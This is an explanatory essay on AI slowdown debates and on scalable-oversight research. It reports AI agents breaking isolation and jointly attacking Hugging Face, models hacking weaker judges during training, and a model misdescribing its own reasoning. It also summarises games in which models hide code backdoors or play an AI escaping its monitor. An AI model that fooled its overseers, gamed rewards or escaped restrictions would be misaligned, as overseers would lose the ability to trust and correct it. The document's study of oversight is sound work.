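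Alexander's argument that the word "smarter" is meaningful is the more convincing one. The common factor shows that abilities have risen together, but not how far they will rise. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, and says only that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this to happen just below the human level. That is reason enough to plan for a superintelligence, though it doesn't show that one is inevitable.

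### What thinking can't speed up

These replies do not refute the claim about observation and experiment. Kelly calls the opposite belief, that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, "thinkism". Cells take time to divide however clever the researcher is, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop, with four spent on thinking and six on experiments. If an AI did the thinking a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over six years. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, or run more of them at once, but would still have to wait for some experiments to finish.

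This makes an overnight cure for ageing unlikely, and it makes Good's intelligence explosion less likely wherever improving AI depends on slow physical work, such as building chip factories. It offers much less protection against dangers that involve no new science. For example, an agent looking for a weakness in a computer network can test its ideas in seconds. AI systems also help to build their successors through software work, although large training runs take time.

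### Would a machine want power?

Pinker has also argued that the scenarios project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and that machines have no reason to want to overthrow their makers. Russell replies that even a machine with no lust for power would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can usually achieve its objective better if it keeps running, whatever that objective is. He also thinks greater intelligence would not correct a bad objective, just as becoming a better driver would not make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

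The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell answers that the program could understand this and not count it as a problem. His reply fits a machine with one fixed objective better than it fits today's language models. These models pick up many human values from the human writing they learn from, although those values did not stop OpenAI's agents in July.

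Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, was not alarmed even after the break-in. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called human extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people take from films, and compared it to the chance of aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is flawed because people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI, not to bring aliens to Earth. Russell made the same point about the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had likened the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

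Steven Pinker makes a better objection, about evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces his complaint that people who fear AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning and add "one dubious assumption after another". If a catastrophe requires six things to be true and each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is 0.5^6, or under 2%. At 80% each, it is 26%, which is within Alexander's range. The chain is therefore a good reason to lower an estimate, but how much to lower it depends on how likely each step is. A catastrophe might also come about by more than one route, which would raise the total.

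In November Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It begins with a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker dismisses estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical column). Pinker is right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but that is a reason to distrust a very low estimate as well as a high one.

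Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, make the same complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say their critics have no standard argument that anyone could answer. One reader objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but the theory behind the fear makes smaller predictions that people can check. One is that capable agents will sometimes break out of their restrictions to reach a goal, as some did in 2026.

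Pinker was also once confident that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with any serious risk. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail. By 2026, IT之家 reports, Pinker was also saying that he hadn't expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly, which weakens his earlier argument considerably. The dangers he now takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents without proper constraints. He thinks talk of doom does nothing to reduce them, and he wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

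These measures overlap with Amodei's proposals. Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Unlike Pinker, Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow development.

### Rules that protect the companies they restrain

A person who takes the danger seriously may still distrust the people proposing the rules. When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, National Review's editors wrote that they were suspicious of "early movers who call for government regulation", The Week reports. The editors feared that Washington would entrench the two men's companies as "virtual utilities". Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

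Rules can favor large companies without any bad faith, because the cost of complying often doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose that outside tests and extra staff cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and half the revenue of one that takes in $100 million. Most proposals exempt weaker models, so small companies avoid the cost until they approach the frontier. They then face all of it just as they begin to compete seriously with the leaders.

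A speed limit may reduce the leading companies' advantage. If the leader has to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, a follower still below the threshold can use that time to catch up. Whether a slowdown would entrench Anthropic and OpenAI therefore depends on which rules governments choose. Critics have a better case against expensive licences than against a limit on the most capable models.

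The motives of AI companies that warn about the technology are hard to judge. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI models and a slowdown could reduce its sales. In September 2026 the technology critic Paris Marx extended the suspicion to the whole industry in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and doubted that it is a trustworthy guide to where its own technology is going. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* also complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that both enthusiasts and doomsayers advertise how powerful AI is.

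A warning can be true even if the executive who gives it benefits from it. National Review's editors acknowledged that the companies might know of troubling developments they hadn't revealed. The charge of self-interest also fits some people better than others. Amodei has a company to protect, but Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers. And the British government's findings about an Anthropic model don't rely on any company's claims.

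### A regulator strong enough to stop AI

The state could also abuse a power to halt AI. An official who can block a model can favour a friendly company, punish a critical one, or keep the best systems for the police and the army. In his 2026 essay *2023*, which explains why he is "not a doomer", Dean Ball says that recent US government actions against the AI industry confirmed many of his fears. He had publicly opposed some of those actions.

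Carlsmith, who favours restraint, concedes that it can centralise AI development as well as its oversight. Inspectors can watch three large projects more easily than three hundred small ones, so a government that wanted a slowdown to work would have a reason to limit the number of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that confining AI to a few trusted developers would also make society more fragile, because many people would depend on the same few systems.

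However, fast development also concentrates power. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the capability of AI systems, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every three months, the leader's system is four times as capable. Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap further, and no law requires the leader to share its system.

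Stephen Casper, who is about to join Harvard's Kennedy School as a professor of public policy, supports a pause for this reason. He told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he is relatively unworried about extinction. He fears a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI and a public that has lost its abilities and influence, and he wants taxes and regulation to restrain the companies. He also opposes research on aligning superintelligence, because it would make such systems faithful to their creators' goals. His position shows that fear of concentrated power doesn't by itself favour either side. Choosing between them requires comparing a regulator, which courts and voters may be able to restrain, with companies that could become too powerful for either to restrain.

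### The race and the benefits

In American politics the main argument against a slowdown is that the United States must stay ahead. President Trump rejected the September calls, saying "We're leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", Business Today reports. He also wrote that the only control AI needs is "a strong and smart (High IQ) president". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can "self-regulate" and that hurried rules would make the United States lose the race, according to The Week.

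Trump's argument works only if whoever builds the most powerful AI can control it. A country would gain nothing by building a superintelligence first if it then lost control of it. People who share his aim of beating China therefore still need to know whether humans can control one.

Vice President JD Vance put the responsibility on the companies, arguing that the developers of the most advanced models already have the power to prevent bad outcomes. He told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." This is an argument against new laws, but it does not rule out a company slowing down on its own. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival.

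Others stress what people would lose by waiting. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in July 2026, argues that warnings about superintelligence sound much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity". AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help others develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that worked against all such viruses. It could also help people deal with asteroid strikes, climate change and failures of the food supply. The essay nevertheless calls for independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems. Some opponents of delay also count the lives that would be lost with each year of waiting.

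The same AI system can help people make both a virus and the vaccine against it, so AI's usefulness doesn't show that it is safe. The order also matters, because a virus can spread around the world while factories are still making the vaccine. If developers slowed work on frontier models, people could still use existing models for medical research.

Russell thinks the argument from benefits actually supports caution, because people will enjoy the benefits only if they avoid a disaster. His example is nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. An accident can delay a technology for longer than a cautious regulator would have. This should worry anyone who wants AI's benefits soon, even if they don't believe AI could cause extinction.

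### Accepting the danger but refusing to stop

Trump and Kaplan oppose a slowdown because they don't believe the catastrophe will happen. Some people who think it could happen fear that the wrong kind of slowdown would make it more likely.

Alexander supports a global pause but opposes asking careful companies, their staff and individual countries to stop alone. He calls that strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, in his view, people's survival will depend on developers who take alignment seriously, and SURA would have removed many of them.

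The more hopeless someone thinks alignment is during a race, the more sense it makes for them to leave the AI industry in protest. Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 60% if careful people stay in the industry and 40% if they leave. If they stay, the overall chance is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60%, or 63%. Leaving does better only if the protest raises the chance of a pause from 10% to more than 46%. But if the chance of survival without a pause is only 10% when they stay and 5% when they leave, the protest has to raise the chance of a pause only to a little over 15%.

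Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He also says that quitting and raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's resignation partly supports that claim, since the heads of three AI companies called for a slowdown within days, though they did not stop building.

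## Whether oversight holds as the capability gap widens

Alexander wants careful people to stay in the AI industry, but their presence helps only if they can oversee what they build. Nobody can test that on a superintelligence, but researchers can have a weak model or a person check a stronger model's work on tasks whose answers the researchers already know. In these experiments, a wider capability gap often makes oversight harder, though the type of task and the quality of the overseer can matter as much.

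### Rating overseers like chess players

The most direct measurements come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the trusted overseer, and a Houdini, a usually stronger model that tries to get past it. They rate both with Elo, the system that chess players use, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H:

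chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half its games. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1, so the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the Houdini is 800 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 1/101, or about 1%.

Each model has a general rating, plus two ratings for each game, one for each role. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The game ratings come from how often each model won. A 400-point lead in general rating may therefore correspond to a lead of much more or much less than 400 points in a particular game.

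Engels and colleagues relate a model's game rating to its general rating with a line in three parts. The line is flat at first, because a model below some level of general ability can't really play the game. Above that level, the game rating rises steadily with the general rating, until the model plays as well as anyone could and the line flattens again. They saw all three parts in a simple game where players take turns adding between one and four to a running count and whoever says "21" wins. Once a model had found the perfect strategy, more general ability didn't help it. An overseer who could play such a game perfectly from the winning side would beat even a superintelligence.

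### Four oversight games

Real oversight is messier, so Engels and colleagues chose four games that resemble parts of it. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the secret killer among them before it eliminates too many. In Debate, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard has to say whether there is one. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

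The researchers fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points above the overseer:

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% | Near zero |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% | 50% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% | Near zero |
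| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% | Near zero |

Debate looks far safer than the others only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, and at this gap the judge does barely better than that. The figures for Wargames and Backdoor Code are close to the 9% in the chess example by coincidence, since they are based on a gap in general ability and assume the best possible chain of overseers.

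The second column is more encouraging. In Debate, stronger judges were better at finding the truth, and debaters didn't get better at winning over the judge as they got stronger. If that continued, a company could improve oversight just by using a better judge. But each of the four question sets had only 20 questions, and on one of them neither judges nor debaters improved much.

Backdoor Code is the worrying case, because the model hiding the flaw (the Houdini) gained more from general ability than the model looking for it (the Guard). Stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they didn't hide their flaws any better. Guards caught working flaws from strong and weak Houdinis about equally often. Part of the Houdinis' gain may therefore disappear once every model can produce a working flaw.

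All four estimates also go beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. In a blog post about an earlier version, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, three of the researchers wrote that the overseer's chances fall to almost zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. That gap is more than three times the range they had measured. In the final paper, Debate levels off near 50% instead.

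### What a chain of overseers adds

The step-by-step plan avoids a wide gap by having each trusted system check one that is only slightly stronger. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that every step succeeds. In the simplest version, each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. If the overseer leads an equally capable system by *a* points in the game, and people want to reach a system D points above the first overseer in n equal steps, then:

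chance that the whole chain holds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n

For a climb of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Overseer has no lead (a = 0) | Overseer leads by 400 points (a = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Without a lead, even an overseer as capable as the system it checks wins only half the time, so each extra step has at best an even chance of success. With a 400-point lead, four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues found the same general pattern, in which chains help when the game favours the overseer and one step is best when it favours the system. In games that favour the overseer very strongly, the ideal number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general ability.

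For oversight to succeed 95% of the time at a single step of the plan, the overseer needs a lead of about 511 points in the game itself. For 99%, it needs about 798. In the three games where guessing doesn't work, Engels and colleagues' best estimate of the chance that the whole chain succeeds over a 400-point climb is 13.5%.

However, they never ran a chain. They measured single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent and that once an overseer has won, it can trust the model it was checking. Catching a model in a game of Mafia doesn't make it aligned, so a real chain would need a further stage in which people corrected the fault and confirmed that it was gone.

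### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training has given more hopeful results, starting with a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a model at the level of GPT-4 using only labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student outperformed its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the very wide performance gap between the two. But the student had no reason to mislead its teacher, whereas a model trying to escape oversight does.

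More teaching isn't always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* also cites later work on language models in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the gain, even when the gap in ability between teacher and student was large.

A change of setting can lower a model's performance more than a weak teacher does. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models, which score a system's answers during training, on preferences from a field they hadn't trained on. Models trained on correct labels scored about 5.2 percentage points below models trained in the new field. Using a weak teacher's labels instead lowered scores by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the method. A superintelligence would constantly create new settings, so good results on familiar tasks are limited evidence that its training would carry over.

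*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office, and Claude lost money. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and more effective oversight, including a second AI agent as chief executive, and the shop did much better. The same system was then installed at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The AI overseer didn't prevent these mistakes, even though it had helped in Anthropic's office.

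### When debate helps a weak judge

The first tests of debate between AI models had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton found that when no such text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. The early gains may have come largely from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, which is an easier problem for oversight than a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it.

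*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answers to programming tasks and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that counts right and wrong answers equally, and made no measurable difference in the other two.

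A smaller capability gap didn't guarantee that debate would help. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, to judge Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%, but it didn't help a judge that solved 52% of the programming tasks to oversee a model that solved 65%. Elasky and colleagues think debate works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. For example, if the critic points out an input that makes a program fail, even a weak judge can try it. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarise it rather than check it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a strong critic can make up for a wide gap when its objections are easy to check.

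### When a model trains against its judge

A judge faces a harder test during training, because training reinforces whatever answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic problems and rewarded them when an AI judge accepted their answers. One model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, which was almost five times the model's size, accepted the answer.

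Over a whole training run, such errors can make a judge useless. At the start, the smallest model solved 33% of new problems, and the weakest judge accepted 62% of its answers. By the end, the model solved only 2%, and that judge accepted practically all of its answers. With the strongest judge, the model still solved 33% at the end, though the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 47% to 58%.

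Wang asked whether the damage depended on the gap between model and judge or on the quality of the judge alone. Better judges were fooled less deeply, and the damage was linked less strongly to the gap than to judge quality. If judge quality alone matters, developers could keep oversight working by improving the judge, even as the gap widens. But 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the model. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the system they oversee.

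In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried to protect a weaker judge by adding a critic. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points lost to the judge's mistakes, or about 45%.

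The stability matters more than the small two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model fooled it sooner, but an extra round of debate offset this.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 150 or lower, which also prevented critics from explaining complicated errors. They think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless someone restrains them. A superintelligence might exploit weaknesses that are much harder to notice than a bias towards length.

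### Human judges

People have done better than some AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in all. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. In the main experiment, they then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

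After a debate, participants' accuracy on questions with two possible answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This supports the idea that people benefit from hearing an opposing argument, but participants were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate.

When the researchers pooled people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements met that standard. An overseer could accept those confident judgements and send the rest for further checking, if there were time.

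Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on panels of three, with some copies instructed to start from a false belief. A copy in the minority switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time when it was right, but only 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. On panels of different models, those in the minority switched more often when they were wrong. This supports the earlier worry about relying on copies of a single model.

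### Proofs that a simple program can check

The best evidence that oversight can survive a very wide gap comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Few people could have produced this work, but a fairly simple program can certify the Lean proofs. The halting-problem proof doesn't rule this out, because the program only has to check a proof that someone gives it.

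In Engels and colleagues' terms, the proof checker has reached the level where no player can do better. If the checker has no faults, no model can get a false proof past it, however capable the model is. Persuasion and fatigue don't affect it either. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

This method does not cover the other manuscripts. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to check them by reading them.

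Most questions about safety resemble those manuscripts more than the Lean proofs. A model might prove that a program never opens a certain file, because a programmer can define "opens" and "file" exactly. Nobody has defined harm, honesty or good advice as exactly. For the dam report, a formal proof could show that the conclusion follows from the flood estimates, but an engineer would still have to decide whether to believe the estimates. Formal proof could keep part of a superintelligence's work under reliable oversight, and the size of that part depends on how many important questions people can state precisely.

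### Persuasion and hidden reasoning

Where people can't use a formal checker, they have to rely on judgement, and AI systems are already good at influencing it. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

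AI persuasion affects every oversight method that ends with a human decision. A system that can talk people into giving money might also talk them into approving a safety case or loosening its restrictions. Debate is a partial answer, since an equally persuasive opponent can point out what is wrong, and the preprint doesn't show that debate would fail. But it does show that human approval is weak evidence when only one side has made its case, as is usual in everyday work, where an AI agent rarely has an opponent.

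Overseers could also lose much of what they learn from models' written reasoning, which Pachocki already considers less reliable than it was. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. If this continues in later models, oversight will get harder even if the capability gap stays the same, because overseers will have less evidence to work with. Developers may be able to reverse this by changing how they train models, so the problem is less fundamental than a gap in understanding.

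### More work than anyone can read

People can't oversee work they don't have time to review, even if they are excellent judges of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has said he barely looks at raw code any more, and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of what the models do.

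Bodkin and colleagues found signs of the same thing in leading open-source AI projects, where people produce more code and reviewers write fewer comments per line. Cleaner code would also need fewer comments, so this doesn't prove that reviewers are paying less attention. But the researchers also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming tool with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. The capability gap can therefore widen both because systems improve and because their overseers get out of practice.

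Better AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency approves 1.5 times as many harmful applications. Human inspectors are also more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of a good system's errors than of a bad one's.

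The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far people can fall behind. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Someone reading one a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 146 days to read them all. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

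Other AI systems could read the messages as fast as the agents wrote them, but this oversight would depend on how reliable AI judges are. Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a frontier company using a scalable oversight method such as debate in production. Companies may be doing so privately, but outsiders have no results to examine.

Companies also don't always use the oversight available to them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and notes that a company may skip checks because of cost or negligence. To detect this, Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, without letting them use AI. If they couldn't explain it, work on it would stop until they could. The audits would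 show a company that it was losing oversight of its work, but nobody would have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry already understands.

### Testing a wider gap

None of these experiments tests a gap nearly as large as the one between people and a superintelligence. The scale used to measure the gap might also stop working, because Chatbot Arena ratings depend on people choosing the better of two answers, and people can't do that reliably when both answers are beyond their understanding.

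Trends fitted to today's models might be too pessimistic about oversight if people can turn more safety questions into ones with exact answers, or if developers train models to be good overseers. They might be too optimistic because Engels and colleagues only instructed their models to deceive. A model trained to deceive, or one with its own reasons for doing so, could be much better at it. A stronger system might also find a strategy that no tested model has used, and the success rate of oversight would then drop suddenly instead of following the trend.

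A better experiment would use a wider range of models. Engels and colleagues did most of their testing between February and April 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. Researchers could fit the lines using pairs of models that are close in ability, publish a prediction for pairs that are far apart, and then test it. They would have to train the stronger models to beat the overseer, and vary the judge's quality separately from the capability gap, with many more combinations than Wang had. Some tasks should have answers that the researchers know but judges consistently get wrong.

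Researchers could also build a real chain of models, in which each model helps to train and check the next. One team would plant a hidden fault in an early model, and another would try to find it without knowing where it was. The experiment would show how often a fault spreads and how many generations pass before anyone notices it, which researchers can't learn by multiplying separate results.

If oversight succeeded across wide capability gaps as often as predicted, developers would have some basis for deciding how large a step they could safely take. If success fell faster than predicted as the gap widened, they would need smaller steps or a different method. The experiment could include only existing systems, so researchers would have to repeat it for each new generation before developers relied on that generation to oversee the next.

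## Whether delay buys more safety than it costs

A slowdown is meant to give researchers time to repeat such experiments for every generation of models. But people will die during the delay of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, and a badly designed pause could end in a sudden jump in capability. Whether delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much safer researchers could make AI with each extra month.

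### What developers would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent that time on alignment.

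This is a good argument about studying misbehaviour, but delay also allows time for other work. Even without capable agents to study, governments in 2023 could have set up testing bodies and drafted laws, and companies could have protected their models from theft. Anthropic spent much of its own delay in late 2026 on this kind of work.

The company delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of people from the teams that build and run its models to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and it was now moving well over 100. It set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also replaced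 some outside software with its own and reviewed its training data to improve alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying holding back models had caused "costly delays".

These figures measure effort, not how far the risk fell. The 18,000 issues could include a few serious flaws and thousands of trivial ones. Most of the work also concerned theft and intrusion, which matter for control but reveal little about a model's aims. When Amodei published the figures on 30 November, the delay was at most a month old, so it was too early to judge any effect on alignment.

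Outsiders can't even check the dates, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches' hostile blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The post still concludes that the company delayed something, because Anthropic's October share prospectus mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk.

AI systems could make each month of delay more productive. In an August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, automated researchers working on faults such as deception and flattery mitigated ten alignment failures. People had already described these failures well enough to measure them, so the AI systems could propose a remedy, test it and try again. If developers can turn a problem into a score, a few months of delay might now be enough for safety work that once took years.

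However, the study provides little evidence about failures that nobody has described yet. OpenAI did not learn that its agents would cooperate to attack another company until they had done it. A better score can also mean just that a model has learned to pass the test, and the study describes forbidden shortcuts that an automated reviewer could miss. Extra time would let people look for unknown failures and check the automated researchers' work, but both depend on human judgement, which AI has not accelerated nearly as much.

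### How far people can see inside a model

Researchers would depend less on tests if they could read a model's aims directly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) traced some of the steps inside one of the company's smaller models. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented "Texas" and then used it to reach "Austin". When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers could show that this explanation was wrong only because they had looked inside the model.

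The same team said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the method captured only part of the computation, and people needed hours to understand what happened on a prompt of a few dozen words, while an agent may work through millions. These figures are old for the field, but Pachocki admitted in 2026 that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over, which suggests that a large gap remains.

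In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei bet that researchers would be able to give a model something like a reliable brain scan within five to ten years, but worried that AI was advancing so quickly that they would not have that long. If his estimate was about right, "an extra year or two" would not be enough by itself. AI could shorten the wait by speeding up the research, and Amodei may be relying on this.

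In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to automate safety research. People who want to slow down agree that time helps, but Amodei expects the risk to fall quickly and Lifland doesn't. This is probably the most important disagreement among them.

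### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

The value of a delay also depends on how fast capability would otherwise grow. The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

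By one estimate, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. In August a public report by the company said AI had sped up work by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and test report released with a new model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. *Anthropic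 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. People who see only public models may therefore learn about an acceleration months late.

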